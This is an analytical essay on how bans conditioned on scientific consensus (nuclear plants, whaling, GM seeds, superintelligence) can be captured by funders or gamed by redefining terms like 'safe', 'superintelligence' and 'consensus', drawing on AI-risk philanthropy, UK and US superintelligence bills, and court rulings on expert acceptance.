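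Field trials can measure how often sterility fails, but more of them would not have settled the main dispute, which was whether a company should be able to make farmers buy new seed every year. The governments put both questions into the same condition when they asked for assessments of "socio-economic impacts" as well as ecological ones. An opponent can therefore raise the question about buying seed whenever scientists seem close to answering the one about sterility.

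### Who can do the work

A drug company can win approval for a new medicine largely through its own efforts, and its opponents can't keep the drug off the market by refusing to act. The people who want to end the bans on reactors and whaling are in a weaker position. A reactor builder in California has to wait for a national waste repository that many other people can obstruct. Whaling countries could supply surveys and accept inspectors, but they still needed the votes of governments that opposed whaling. A developer of sterile seeds could approach a single sympathetic government with laboratory data. The recommendation on seeds was therefore less likely to block them wrongly, but also less able to prevent a careless approval.

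The scientific part of the whaling dispute went better than the rest because the task was clear. A named committee had to produce a way of setting catch limits, and everyone could see when it had finished. Member countries could have made the inspection task equally clear by stating in advance how many observers they wanted, what records whalers must keep, and what would happen once a country complied. They could also have attached a consequence to the 1990 deadline, though letting a ban lapse on a set date risks lifting it when it should stay in place.

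State legislatures could repeal their nuclear bans by passing another law, without waiting for the waste problem to be solved or needing a three-quarters vote. This limits the damage a badly designed condition can do, but the condition also offers little protection once a majority wants the plants. A ban on superintelligence passed as ordinary law would have the same weakness, even if its terms required scientific consensus before it could be lifted.

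When the real objection to a practice is moral, lawmakers can ban it without attaching a scientific condition. Iceland's government plans to introduce a bill in February 2027 to ban whaling permanently, according to The Straits Times' *Iceland to propose whaling ban next February, leaving Norway and Japan isolated* (2026). Campaigners there cite ethical, veterinary and legal reasons as well as conservation. Whalers can still argue against the bill, and a later parliament can repeal the ban, but the ban would not depend on a catch formula, so scientists would not have to spend eight years devising one that the government had already decided not to use.

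## Philanthropic money for AI risk work and the charge of pessimist capture

A ban on superintelligence that lasts until scientists agree it is safe could remain after it is no longer needed if someone paid enough of them to keep doubting. Critics who allege pessimist capture say that a few rich donors already pay for much of the research, advice and campaigning that describes AI as an extinction risk, so agreement among those experts is partly bought. If lifting the ban required 90 votes from a panel of 100, donors would need only 11 dependable doubters to block it.

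### The charge

Politico's *How a billionaire-backed network of AI advisers took over Washington* (2023) reported that Open Philanthropy was funding the salaries of more than a dozen AI fellows in congressional offices, federal agencies and think tanks. Open Philanthropy, since renamed Coefficient Giving, gets most of its money from Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna. It paid the fellows through the Horizon Institute for Public Service, a nonprofit it had effectively created in 2022. Three senators leading work on AI legislation each had a Horizon fellow working on AI or biosecurity. Another fellow had joined Senator Richard Blumenthal's office straight from OpenAI while Blumenthal was proposing licences for advanced AI.

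Deborah Raji, an AI researcher at Berkeley, told Politico that the focus on extinction would steer lawmakers away from present problems such as bias, misinformation and threats to privacy. *The truth about how the AI sausage is being made in Washington* (Lazzaro, 2023) described the network as "covertly wielding influence". That is too strong for the fellowships themselves, because Horizon named its fellows on its website and federal law allows nonprofits to pay them. But David Skaggs, a former chairman of the Office of Congressional Ethics, thought paying them through Horizon looked like an attempt to hide the source of the money.

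David Sacks, a venture capitalist who became an adviser to Donald Trump, went much further in November 2025, blaming public distrust of AI on a $1 billion plot by a "Doomer Industrial Complex", according to Fortune (2025). He meant a network of billionaires linked to effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good with limited money.

Sacks relied on research by Nirit Weiss-Blatt, who has spent years mapping organisations that warn about AI. In a post on her Techdirt profile, she says the Future of Life Institute, which released the *Statement on Superintelligence*, gave the Center for Humane Technology $500,000 for work that included "messaging cohesion" among people worried about extinction. The phrase suggests the institute was paying to get these people to say the same things, though campaigns of every kind coordinate their messages.

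The Dossier's 2026 article *$7,600 Per Doomer Dispatch* applies the charge to journalism. It attacks the Tarbell fellowships, which have placed reporters at NBC News, Bloomberg and The Guardian with money that comes partly from Coefficient Giving. The article is openly partisan. It identifies a possible conflict of interest, but a link between a donor and a reporter doesn't show that the reporter would have written something different without the money.

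### Where the money went

The table lists some of the larger grants. The figures for Open Philanthropy up to 2023 come from Politico, and those for Epoch AI come from its *Our Funding*. The last row comes from the Survival and Flourishing Fund's *Further Funding Opportunities Based on the SFF-2025 S-Process Round* (2025), which describes a round of grants funded by Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype.

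| Donor | Recipient | Year | Amount | Purpose |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open Philanthropy | OpenAI | 2017 | $30 million | AI safety work |
| Open Philanthropy | Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), Georgetown University | 2019 and 2021 | $97 million | Technology policy think tank |
| Open Philanthropy | Horizon | 2022 | Nearly $3 million | First group of fellows |
| Open Philanthropy | Center for AI Safety | 2022 | $5.2 million | Not stated |
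| Open Philanthropy | RAND, a think tank | 2023 | $15.5 million | $5.5 million for AI risks, $10 million for biosecurity |
| Coefficient Giving | Epoch AI | 2025 | $8.6 million | Mostly general support |
| Coefficient Giving | Epoch AI | 2026, to October | $26.1 million | General support, data-centre tracking, computing |
| Jaan Tallinn | 89 organisations | 2025 | $34.9 million | Mostly AI |

The grants up to 2023 total about $151 million, and a fifth of that went to OpenAI. These are individual grants, not the donors' yearly totals, so they can't be used to confirm or refute Sacks's figure of $1 billion.

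*SFF 2025 funding by cause area* puts AI's share of the Tallinn round at 86%, or about $30 million, based on a brief look at the recipients' websites. The fund expected to distribute $20 million to $40 million in 2026, according to an announcement reposted by Granted AI.

Industry has far more money than the philanthropies that fund AI risk work. By October 2023 Microsoft had invested $13 billion in OpenAI, more than 400 times Open Philanthropy's grant to the company. Industry also has far better access to British ministers. lgonza's *How effective is ControlAI's parliamentary outreach* counts 530 ministerial meetings about AI with industry and its allies between late 2024 and the end of 2025, compared with about one for the campaign group ControlAI.

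These ratios don't show who influences a small field, because most of the industry's money pays for computers and engineers. Suppose 300 people study catastrophic risks from AI full time, at a cost of $200,000 each. The $30 million from the Tallinn round would pay for half of them, while a company could spend a hundred times as much on data centres without employing any of them. If the relevant field were instead 10,000 AI scientists, the same $30 million would pay for only 1.5%. The charge of pessimist capture is much more serious if a law counts only specialists in AI risk than if it counts all AI researchers.

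### Whether donors choose people who already worry

The argument for pessimist capture is that donors select people who share their beliefs, that this shifts opinion in the field, and that outsiders then mistake the field's opinion for independent judgement.

Some direct evidence supports the first step. In August 2022 an Open Philanthropy document said the fellowship would consider people "who share Open Philanthropy's interests in global catastrophic risks". It also said the programme valued ideological diversity and didn't expect any particular worldview. Remco Zwetsloot, Horizon's director, told Politico that Horizon does not screen applicants for belief in long-term AI risks. People can be interested in a risk without thinking it is large, but those who think it is large are probably more likely to apply.

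Donors also choose which questions researchers study, as the food industry does. Open Philanthropy gave RAND $5.5 million to study "potential risks from advanced AI", so a panel would probably learn little about AI's benefits from the results.

However, the donors don't always favour the most alarmed people. A comment under *Politico article on Open Phil, Horizon Fellowship, and EA* cites the campaigner Holly Elmore, who says many effective altruist institutions avoid funding public campaigns for a pause in AI because doing so could reduce their influence. If she is right, these funders have been passing over some of the people most committed to a ban.

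Some of the work philanthropic funders pay for is also useful to both sides. Coefficient Giving funds Epoch's public tracker of AI data centres, and it paid for improvements to FrontierMath, the mathematics test that OpenAI originally funded.

Refusing industry money can leave a research group more dependent on philanthropists. The research organisation GovAI doesn't accept donations from for-profit organisations, and its *Conflict of Interest* policy says most of its funding has come from Open Philanthropy. The policy requires staff with moderate or strong conflicts to withdraw from the affected decisions. But withdrawing can't remove a conflict that all staff share because the same donor helps pay their salaries.

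### Whether the money has shifted the field

Fellowships could shift opinion in the way Holman and Bruner modelled, by changing who joins the field. Suppose 20 of the 100 people advising Congress on AI think extinction is a serious risk. Each year ten advisers leave at random, and donors pay for five of their replacements, all five of whom share that view. If the other five replacements resemble the original advisers, the share who hold the view rises from 20% to about 36% in five years.

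Founders Pledge's *Horizon Institute for Public Service* says that everyone who had completed Horizon's fellowship remained in policy or public service. Funded institutions also share senior people. Jason Matheny was the founding director of CSET, then worked in the White House and later led RAND, which received its 2023 grants to spend at his discretion. According to the Washington Examiner's *Effective Altruism-linked nonprofit placed fellows in key government offices, secured influence*, Matheny told a RAND meeting that October that its analyses had informed new export controls and a forthcoming executive action on AI. This is evidence that RAND had influence, but its analyses may have deserved it.

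Philanthropy can't explain all the worry. Hinton and the company heads who signed the 2023 statement on extinction share it. The UK's AI Security Institute, a government body, has also warned of a possible "catastrophic, irreversible loss of control", in a passage read out in the House of Lords (Hansard (2026)). But the institute's independence is less clear than Hinton's. Politico reported in 2023 that researchers linked to effective altruism largely dominated British efforts to regulate advanced AI, so people from the same network may hold government jobs.

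These cases show that some serious experts would be worried even without the donors. They don't show how many, which matters under a 90% rule. Donors could be right about everything and still raise the share of worried specialists from 8% to 15%, enough to block a consensus that would otherwise have formed.

There may also be pressure in the other direction. Miotti, Amadori and Alfour say in *Preventing extinction from ASI on a $50M yearly budget* that many researchers at AI companies fear extinction but won't say so publicly. If so, public statements understate the worry inside industry. Their evidence is mostly conversation at house parties in the San Francisco Bay Area, so a confidential survey of company researchers would be far more useful.

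### One donor behind several voices

In September 2023 Jeff Alstott of RAND and Dewey Murdick, CSET's executive director, testified to a Senate subcommittee about long-term risks from AI. Senator Mitt Romney said that testimony from Alstott and others "underscored the fright that exists in my soul". Open Philanthropy had given millions of dollars to both RAND and CSET. A senator who didn't know about the grants could have counted them as two independent institutions.

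RAND says it has strict rules against funders influencing its conclusions, and CSET says it has complete discretion over its research. Both statements may be true, but academics with industry funding give similar assurances. Independence after a grant does not show that the funder chose its recipients neutrally, whether the funder is a philanthropy or a company.

The 2023 extinction statement raises a similar problem. The Center for AI Safety organised it a few months after Open Philanthropy gave the centre $5.2 million. ControlAI now cites the statement in the declaration it asks British lawmakers to sign. A lawmaker who hears from the centre, RAND and ControlAI may think three groups have reached the same view independently. Because of this overlap, later references to the statement shouldn't count as new evidence. The overlap doesn't discredit the signatures, since many signatories had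 no need of Open Philanthropy's money.

Openness about authorship matters too. In April 2023 Alstott sent members of another donor network a plan for licensing advanced AI. He said he had shared it with about 40 congressional staffers, and asked the recipients to "keep this document and attribution off the public internet". RAND said he asked because the plan wasn't final. Critics of industry would have been suspicious if a Monsanto scientist had circulated a draft law on weedkillers with the same request, and the same suspicion is fair here.

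### ControlAI and the Lords debate

ControlAI, a nonprofit based in Britain, wants an international prohibition on superintelligence. It says on its *About Us* page that it has "authored draft bills for the UK and US", and on its page about British work it invites members of parliament to "table our bill" (ControlAI).

On 29 January 2026 Lord Hunt of Kings Heath opened a House of Lords debate on an international moratorium by thanking ControlAI for its support. Baroness Foster of Aghadrumsee also thanked the group and cited the *Statement on Superintelligence*. Neither explained what the support involved, but Hansard at least records that it existed.

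Ten people spoke besides the minister who replied for the government. Five favoured a moratorium. The other five thought it was impossible for now, unenforceable, ineffective, dangerous if only one side observed it, or wrong in principle. So although ControlAI helped to get the subject debated, it didn't control what the speakers argued. Andrea (2026) says in *ControlAI 2025 Impact Report* that the group's coalition of lawmakers "led to" two debates in the Lords. That is plausible, but peers might have raised the subject anyway.

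Lord Hunt also praised a new government programme that will bring AI experts into Whitehall with $1 million from Meta. Anyone who thinks Horizon's fellows create a conflict of interest should be at least as concerned about Meta's, because Meta is a developer with products to sell and its fellows will build tools for the government that regulates it. People who object to Meta's money also have little reason to excuse Horizon's.

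By May 2026, 125 British lawmakers had signed ControlAI's declaration, which says superintelligent AI would compromise national and global security and asks for "binding regulation on the most powerful AI systems". It doesn't ask for a ban, so signing it doesn't show that a lawmaker supports one. The analysis by lgonza praises the campaign as one of the fastest in recent British politics, but discloses that ControlAI staff helped found the group its authors belong to.

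ControlAI discloses less about its funding. Neither its About Us page nor the summary of its 2025 results names a donor. The entry for its Washington office in Germany's register of lobbyists (Bundestag, 2026) lists between €110,001 and €120,000 in donations from February to December 2025. At least 92% of that was an unrestricted gift from Secure Future Research, whose own funders the entry doesn't list. The donations are too small to be ControlAI's whole budget, since the group had between 9 and 15 full-time staff.

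Miotti and colleagues want to raise ControlAI's budget to about $50 million a year. They invite gifts of $100,000 or more and say the group isn't set up to take smaller ones, so a few donors are likely to remain important. In the United States ControlAI is a 501(c)(4), a kind of nonprofit that can lobby and generally doesn't have to name its donors publicly. Epoch, by contrast, lists its grants by donor, month and amount. ControlAI has at least as strong a reason to publish such a list, because it drafts laws and helps peers prepare for debates.

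Opponents of AI risk work use some of the same methods. According to Obsolete, marketing agencies have offered influencers deals such as $5,000 per TikTok video to warn about China's progress in AI on behalf of Build American AI, the nonprofit sister of the industry's political fund, Leading the Future. WIRED (2026) reports that many influencers don't always disclose who pays them. ControlAI also pays for videos. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reports that the videos on ControlAI's own YouTube channel together received just over 8,000 views in 2025 and 2026, while a single paid collaboration received 1.6 million. In both cases money determines how many people hear an argument, so a message's popularity is weak evidence of what the public thought before the campaign.

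ControlAI measures its progress by counting the lawmakers who sign and the speeches they make about extinction. Miotti and colleagues say they consider it a failure when staff spend time promoting other concerns, such as job losses. This is a sensible way to run a campaign, but it rewards staff for spreading a conclusion rather than for checking whether it is right. ControlAI is therefore better treated as an advocate than as one of the experts whose agreement counts.

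### Whether alarm helps AI companies

Economists use the phrase "Baptists and bootleggers" for an alliance between people who want a rule on principle and people who profit from it. In the original story, Baptists campaigned to ban alcohol sales on Sundays because they thought drinking was wrong, and bootleggers benefited because the ban closed their legal competitors.

In the case of AI, the Baptists are the people sincerely worried about its risks, and the bootleggers are the largest companies. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, has urged Congress to license developers of advanced AI. Raji argues that licensing would entrench the few companies able to cope with it. Kayser-Bril (2026), in *How “existential risk” became the AI industry’s most successful strategy*, contrasts AI companies with the cigarette makers, who responded to the threat of regulation in 1953 by asking for more research.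 In his account, AI companies protect themselves by talking about potential future risks instead.

Open Philanthropy's spokesman, Mike Levine, replied that rules aimed at the most powerful models would burden the richest companies and spare smaller ones, whose systems are less dangerous. Whether the rules would spare smaller companies depends on where the law draws the line. Exempting small models would help companies that never plan to build large ones, but the rules would still hinder a newcomer trying to catch up with OpenAI. The companies also disagreed about licensing. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, opposed it in 2023 because it "looks like picking winners".

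Some funders had ties to these companies. Moskovitz took part in a $124 million investment in Anthropic in 2021. He promised to put any returns into philanthropy. In 2023 Luke Muehlhauser, an Open Philanthropy official, sat on Anthropic's board, and Open Philanthropy's former chief executive, Holden Karnofsky, was married to Anthropic's president. Levine said Muehlhauser had no financial interest in Anthropic.

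That promise removes most of his personal gain but not the whole conflict of interest. If Anthropic prospers, his philanthropy has more to give away, so researchers who depend on it have an indirect stake in the company's success. That stake would encourage them to support rules Anthropic can tolerate and discourage them from supporting a ban on its most ambitious work.

The Baptists-and-bootleggers claim therefore fits licensing much better than it fits the prohibition in the Statement. A real ban on superintelligence would stop the largest companies from building the product they hope to sell. They could still benefit if the ban exempted approved developers, because that would create the monopoly Dean Ball warned about. Lord Clement-Jones told the Lords that ControlAI's proposals include both a ban on deliberately developing superintelligence and licences for advanced AI, so the same campaign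 could harm the companies through the ban and protect them through the licences.

Sacks says the alarm about AI risk is a plot that turns people against AI, while Kayser-Bril says it is the industry's most successful defence. They can't both be right about its overall effect, though each may be right about particular policies. Neither charge shows whether the warnings are true.

### What would show capture

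These accounts show conflicts of interest and funding concentrated among a few donors, but they don't show that the money changed experts' conclusions. The same was true of Abdalla and Abdalla's figures on technology companies and academics, so it would be inconsistent to call one group captured and clear the other. The case against the tobacco industry was stronger because it included Barnes and Bero's comparison of reviews and the industry's internal records.

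Researchers could make a similar comparison by giving funded and unfunded experts the same safety case for an AI system, with the developer's name removed. If the funded experts judged the system more dangerous, researchers would then need to find out what those experts believed before they were funded. Suppose 80% of funded experts and 50% of the others put the chance of catastrophe at 10% or more. If 75% of the funded group already thought so before their first grant, selection could explain 25 points of the 30-point gap, and the money could have raised the group's share by at most five points.

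The Survival and Flourishing Fund's process allows another test. In 2025 it asked twelve people to recommend grants, and it published recommendations beyond those Tallinn was funding. Researchers could compare organisations that narrowly received money with similar ones that narrowly missed it, and see whether their published views diverged. There were only 89 recipients, few of them near the cutoff, so the comparison could detect only a large effect. Some organisations that missed out may also have found other donors with the same outlook.

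Renewal decisions would be the most revealing evidence, just as Winkle's lost contracts were in heart research. If Coefficient Giving or Tallinn regularly dropped grantees who concluded the risk was small, while renewing equally competent ones who concluded it was large, that would be strong evidence that they were selecting grantees for their beliefs. To check this, someone outside the foundations would need the list of grants, the rejected applications and the reasons for each refusal.

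## Redefining "safe" and "consensus" to settle the outcome

Donors and companies can shift a consensus by changing who works in a field. Someone who controls the wording of a condition can change the outcome without changing any expert's views.

Suppose a law bans superintelligence until AI scientists broadly agree that it is safe. A minister who wants the ban gone could rule that the latest system doesn't count as superintelligence. Or the minister could decide that "safe" means no more dangerous than last year's models, that only people who have built such systems are AI scientists, or that holding a consultation amounts to reaching agreement. A minister who wants to keep the ban can interpret the same terms in the opposite way.

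| What changes | A meaning that helps to lift a ban | A meaning that helps to keep it |
|---|---|---|
| The banned object | So narrow that the new product falls outside it | So broad that ordinary products fall inside it |
| The safety standard | No riskier than what people already use | No risk at all |
| The relevant community | Only those who practise the technique | Everyone with a related degree, including committed opponents |
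| Agreement | Consultation, or a lack of objections | Near-unanimity, or the assent of a whole society |

Drafters have to choose some meaning for each term, so a narrow or broad definition isn't evidence of manipulation. Reinterpreting a term later to change the verdict is gaming, but openly rewriting the condition, as New Jersey did with nuclear waste, is not.

### What counts as superintelligence

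In September 2026 the Labour MP Alex Sobel introduced a bill to ban superintelligence in Britain. The campaign group ControlAI wrote it with help from the parliamentary lawyer Daniel Greenberg, according to the group's *UK ASI Draft Bill*.

ControlAI's draft *Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill* defines superintelligence by its power over the state. Section 3 covers any AI system that can seriously damage national security because it can "neutralise, displace, circumvent, subvert, or render ineffective" the armed forces, the government, the intelligence services or the police. Pinsent Masons' *Lawmakers seek ban on ‘superintelligent’ AI* and Mondaq's *Will The UK Change Its Course On AI Regulation?* (2026) both quote the definition in the bill as introduced, which differs from the draft only in using "capability" instead of "capabilities".

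Sobel told Parliament that nobody knows how to keep superintelligent AI under human control, and compared it to a rogue power inside the country's own data centres. ControlAI praised a similar test in an American bill on more technical grounds. It argued that a definition based on the power to overcome a government targets the AI that could cause extinction, without requiring drafters to predict how such a system would work (TRT Haber's *ABD'de süper yapay zekaya 20 yıl hapis önerisi*).

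This partly answers Dean Ball's complaint that any workable definition would cover systems people want. The model he imagined, brilliant at mathematics and coding, would be legal unless it could also defeat the state. But its skill at coding might well give it that power. A much less intelligent system that could do little except disable the army's communications might also count as superintelligence.

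The draft has no clause for lifting the ban, so Parliament would have to repeal or amend the law even if every AI scientist agreed that superintelligence was safe. But safety could still matter in court because of how the draft defines superintelligence. A developer on trial could argue that its system was so tightly controlled that it couldn't damage anyone's security, and therefore wasn't superintelligence. The jury would then have to decide whether the system was safe, even though scientists hadn't settled that question.

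ControlAI seems to have wanted to prevent this. A developer accused of deliberately building superintelligence can't cite the benefits it hoped for or voluntary safety codes as a defense. If the charge is recklessness, the court gives no credit for precautions meant to manage a superintelligence's risks rather than prevent its creation. Neither provision defines "can cause serious damage" for a system that its owner has locked away.

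In practice the bill would apply much earlier, to what ControlAI calls precursors. These include an AI system's skill at attacking computers, manipulating people, acquiring money and developing dangerous technology. Developers would have to take precautions against any "material" improvement in these skills, meaning one that a person with relevant expertise would consider meaningful. So the bill does rely on expert judgement here, though not on consensus. The prosecution and the defence could each find an expert to support them.

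The draft also bans automated AI research, with a maximum sentence of life imprisonment. The ban covers only research in which AI acts with "material autonomy", which excludes any system whose objectives and methods a person has approved before each material stage. A company could ask a manager to approve every stage without reading much. For the dangerous skills, ControlAI blocked this tactic by disregarding human involvement that is "nominal or perfunctory", but it left those words out of the part on automated research. A court might still refuse to count such approval, but the company could argue that it meets the draft's terms.

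ControlAI has also used a different definition. Its *UK AI Kill Switch Amendment*, which would let ministers shut down data centres in an emergency, defines superintelligence as AI that "can autonomously compromise national security, escape human oversight, and upend international stability". A powerful system that obeyed a hostile operator could meet the bill's definition but not the amendment's.

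Neither definition is likely to become law soon. More than 70 MPs and peers asked the prime minister, Andy Burnham, to back Sobel's bill (Stan, 2026, *70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no*). The government has said a ban isn't the "right approach", although it is exploring narrower measures (Figueiredo, 2026, *UK govt won't back ban on superintelligent AI*). The bill is due for its second reading on 13 November 2026 and, according to Mondaq's *AI Judgment Day On The Horizon, While UK Lawmakers Play Catch Up*, will probably go no further.

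Burnham prefers the principle that "humans must always retain control over AI systems", set out in 10 Downing Street's *We need to draw a line in the sand*. This would restrict how AI is run, whatever the system's abilities, so a company that convinced inspectors its staff were in control could build a system of any power. Burnham also wants independent experts to check how developers manage the risks, so the choice of experts would matter at least as much as it does for a ban.

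### Three weeks and two definitions

Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar narrowed their definition of artificial superintelligence before they introduced their US bill. *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, their summary from 3 September 2026, covered AI that could "match or exceed" human performance across "a broad range of domains or tasks", or that someone could easily modify to do so. By 23 September, the sponsors were describing AI that "exceeds" human performance "across most domains", in a press release the Orlando Advocate reprinted as *Sanders, Casar Introduce Legislation to Create New Federal Agency*. Both versions also cover AI with the ability to disempower humanity.

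A model might equal people at 45 of 100 kinds of mental work, beat them at another 30 and do worse at the rest. The earlier wording would probably cover it, since it at least equals people at 75 kinds, which is a broad range. The later wording would not, because it beats them at only 30, well short of most. Neither summary specifies whether "human" means an average adult or the best specialist in each field, and that choice could affect which models are covered more than the change of wording did.

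Caleb Max, who leads an association that favours business-friendly AI laws, told reporters that some executives could say they had already crossed the bill's threshold, which would make the bill a ban on AI in general. The bill would have a new federal department supervise the destruction of any superintelligence. If the definition were broad enough to cover current models, an official who applied it would have to order the destruction of products that millions of people use, and so would have a strong reason to rule that those models didn't qualify.

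Like the British draft, the American bill bans superintelligence permanently, as the Los Angeles Times' *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026) reports. Senator Bernie Sanders's office quotes him giving a narrower reason, that he wants to prohibit "systems that humanity cannot fully control". The ban would still apply if scientists learned to control a superintelligence completely, even though his reason for it no longer would.

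The bill also pauses work on less powerful systems. The Standard's *Democrat calls for AI development pause and superintelligence ban* reports that this pause lasts until the new department is fully staffed and has issued the required safety rules. Scientists would sit on an advisory board, but the pause could end without their agreement. Congress could prolong the pause for years by refusing to fund the department, or the secretary could end it quickly by issuing weak rules.

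The secretary could also change what the pause covers. In the House bill, it applies to systems trained with at least 10^25 operations, and the secretary adjusts that figure every year. A secretary free to raise it tenfold each time could exempt everything below 10^27 within two years. Some power to adjust the figure makes sense because developers keep finding ways to train equally capable models with less computing, but that would usually be a reason to lower it.

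ControlAI drafted the British bill and also advised on the American one, according to the Turkish news report *Yapay zekâda işler ciddileşti! “Çernobil boyutunda felaket” uyarısı geldi*, published by Mynet. If so, the similarity between the two definitions doesn't show that the two groups of lawmakers reached the same view independently, and ControlAI's praise for the American wording is partly praise for its own advice.

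### Where the scientists went

The *Statement on Superintelligence* asks for a ban that scientific consensus and public support could end. In March 2026, Sanders quoted it approvingly in the findings of a U.S. Senate bill, the *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026), but the bill's operative clause sets a different condition. It bars anyone from building or upgrading an AI data centre until Congress passes laws that require federal approval of AI products, protect workers and prevent harm from the centres themselves. One of those laws must also expressly end the moratorium.

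This wording makes it very difficult to wrongly lift the moratorium by reinterpreting the condition, because no official or panel can announce that it has been met. It adds little protection if Congress changes its mind, because Congress could repeal the moratorium without satisfying any of the conditions.

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's draft treaty is closer to the Statement, since it would halt the development of superintelligence only until it could proceed safely. But the United States and China, as the first members of the treaty's Executive Council, would presumably decide when development was safe. They could take scientific advice and still agree to lift the halt for military or commercial reasons. Either could also prolong the halt if the council needed both to agree to lift it.

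Lawmakers and campaigners have turned the Statement's demand into permanent bans, an administrative pause and a decision by governments. The drafters had good reasons to avoid a consensus clause, which is hard to write and easy to manipulate. But someone who signed the Statement because it promised a way to lift the prohibition, as Daniel Kokotajlo thought it did, would find no such promise in either bill to ban superintelligence.

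In September 2026, Donald Trump told the United Nations that American government documents would use "super intelligence" in place of "artificial intelligence", because "artificial" made it sound fake. Common Dreams' *Sanders, Casar Unveil Bill to Ban AI Superintelligence* judged from his remarks that he didn't know the term had a specific meaning. The change would affect petitions and opinion polls that rely on the word's ordinary meaning, though not a statute with its own definition, since people who hear "superintelligence" used for a chatbot may see no reason to ban it.

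### Safe compared with what

Suppose 100 experts all estimate that a new AI system has a 1-in-1,000 chance of causing a catastrophe, and that the system it would replace has a 1-in-800 chance. They would all say that the new system is at least as safe as the old one, but also that it is not free of catastrophic risk. A minister could quote either answer accurately and announce a unanimous consensus that the system is safe or that it is unsafe.

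Regulators of GM crops faced this choice in the early 1990s. In 1993 the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, endorsed a comparative approach known as substantial equivalence. If a new food was substantially equivalent to one that people already ate, regulators could treat it as equally safe. This had a sensible basis, because even familiar foods had not been proved safe. Ordinary potatoes contain natural toxins, for example, so requiring proof of zero risk would have held GM potatoes to a standard that ordinary potatoes couldn't meet either.

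Erik Millstone, Eric Brunner and Sue Mayer argued in *Nature* in 1999 that regulators had never defined how different a GM food could be from its conventional counterpart before it stopped being "substantially equivalent". They also said that a food's chemical composition didn't reliably predict whether it was toxic, and that the concept of substantial equivalence gave companies an excuse to avoid biological tests.

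At that time, European law let companies sell some GM foods after a simple notification if the foods were substantially equivalent to existing ones. Used this way, the concept favoured approval, because a finding of similarity replaced a full assessment. In 2000, an expert consultation for two United Nations agencies said that the comparison was a starting point for assessing safety, not an assessment in itself. The EU abolished the notification procedure for GM foods in 2003.

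Opponents can use the same concept to reach the opposite conclusion by insisting that any measurable difference disproves equivalence. A large enough set of comparisons, like the one in the G-TwYST feeding trials, will nearly always show some differences by chance.

The Delaney Clause, a zero-risk rule in American law, forbids colour additives that cause cancer in people or animals. In the 1980s the FDA tried to approve two dyes because it considered their risks trivial. It estimated the lifetime risk of cancer at no more than 1 in 9 million for one dye and at 1 in 19 billion for the other. A federal appeals court ruled against the agency in *Public Citizen v. Young* (1987) because Congress had made no exception for tiny risks. The FDA's view of the danger was reasonable, but it was trying to replace the standard in the statute with one it preferred. Congress later replaced a similar rule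 for pesticide residues in food with a standard of "reasonable certainty of no harm", but did so openly, by passing a law.

A comparative standard can also loosen over time. Suppose each new AI model may be up to 10% riskier than the one before it and still count as equivalent. After ten models, the permitted risk is 2.6 times the original, although no single approval looked careless. Comparing every model with the same fixed baseline would prevent this.

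In February 2026, Anthropic rewrote its Responsible Scaling Policy, the company's own rules for handling dangerous models. It had previously pledged to pause development if its safeguards were inadequate. Under the new version, it would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor, according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026). Two evenly matched companies with this rule could both continue development, however weak their safeguards, because neither would have a significant lead.

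A respectable argument for the change is that a company that stops alone may just hand the lead to a less careful rival and make nobody safer. That is a strategic reason to continue, but it doesn't make the company's own model any less dangerous. Anthropic changed the rule in public, which is better than keeping the old pledge and declaring weak safeguards adequate. But under both versions, the company decided whether its condition was met and could rewrite that condition when it became burdensome. A government that had relied on the original pledge instead of passing a law would have lost that protection without any say in the change.

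### Whose acceptance counts

American courts have used a consensus condition for more than a century. In *Frye v. United States* (1923), a murder defendant wanted to introduce the results of an early lie detector, which measured blood pressure. The court refused because it required a scientific technique to have "gained general acceptance in the particular field in which it belongs", and physiologists and psychologists had not accepted this one. Under *Frye*, courts exclude such evidence by default and admit it if experts in the field generally accept the technique.

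The outcome then depends on how the "particular field" is defined. Bite-mark analysts claim they can link an injury on a victim's skin to a suspect's teeth. If the field is bite-mark analysis, only the acceptance of people who believe in the technique enough to practise it, and who earn fees from it, counts. If the field also includes statisticians and researchers who study how skin distorts, the outcome may be very different. Suppose 38 of 40 analysts accept the method, but only 46 of 460 other scientists do. Acceptance is 95% in the narrow field and about 17% in the broad one.

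A narrowly defined field also tends to lose its dissenters. A dentist who loses confidence in bite-mark analysis will probably stop offering it, and so leave the community whose opinion counts. Agreement among the remaining analysts then rises, as it would among an AI company's safety staff if the doubters resigned.

The President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology, a panel that advised the White House, examined bitemark analysis in 2016 and found that it didn't meet the scientific standards for validity. The council described a study in which certified analysts looked at photographs of 100 injuries and were first asked whether there was enough evidence to say if each injury was a human bite. The 38 analysts who completed the study accepted the technique in general, but they all agreed on this first question in only four of the 100 cases.

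Some judges saw the problem early. In *People v. Kelly* (1976), California's Supreme Court considered voiceprints, which are supposed to identify speakers from recordings. The main witness ran a police voice-identification unit and was a leading promoter of the method. The court doubted that someone with such a stake in it could impartially report what scientists in general thought of it.

In *Daubert v. Merrell Dow Pharmaceuticals* (1993), the US Supreme Court replaced the Frye standard in federal trials. General acceptance became just one factor, and judges now also consider whether anyone has tested a technique and how often it produces errors. Several states still use Frye. Daubert's criteria are better, but judges have admitted bite-mark evidence under both standards, so the newer one works only if judges demand the tests.

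Requiring agreement from a broad community can exclude good evidence, because few biologists outside a speciality may understand a sound new method of DNA analysis. For superintelligence, a community limited to people who train frontier models would favour lifting a ban, for the same reasons that bite-mark analysts favour bite-mark evidence. One limited to specialists in catastrophic risk might favour keeping the ban, because people who think the risk is small have less reason to study it.

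OpenAI and Microsoft chose an expert panel to decide whether OpenAI had achieved artificial general intelligence (AGI), a loose term for AI that can match people at most tasks. The decision was worth billions of dollars because some of their contract terms depended on when OpenAI achieved AGI. The Information reported in 2024 that the companies had at one stage defined AGI by the ability to earn about $100 billion in profits. An accountant could check that definition, but a popular system could meet it without matching people at most tasks, and a very capable system sold cheaply could fail it.

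In October 2025 OpenAI and Microsoft announced that an independent panel of experts would verify any claim by OpenAI to have reached AGI. OpenAI was to share revenue with Microsoft until the panel verified such a claim, so OpenAI stood to gain from early verification and Microsoft from a delay. The announcement didn't name the experts, define AGI or give a voting rule, so each company had a reason to fight over all three.

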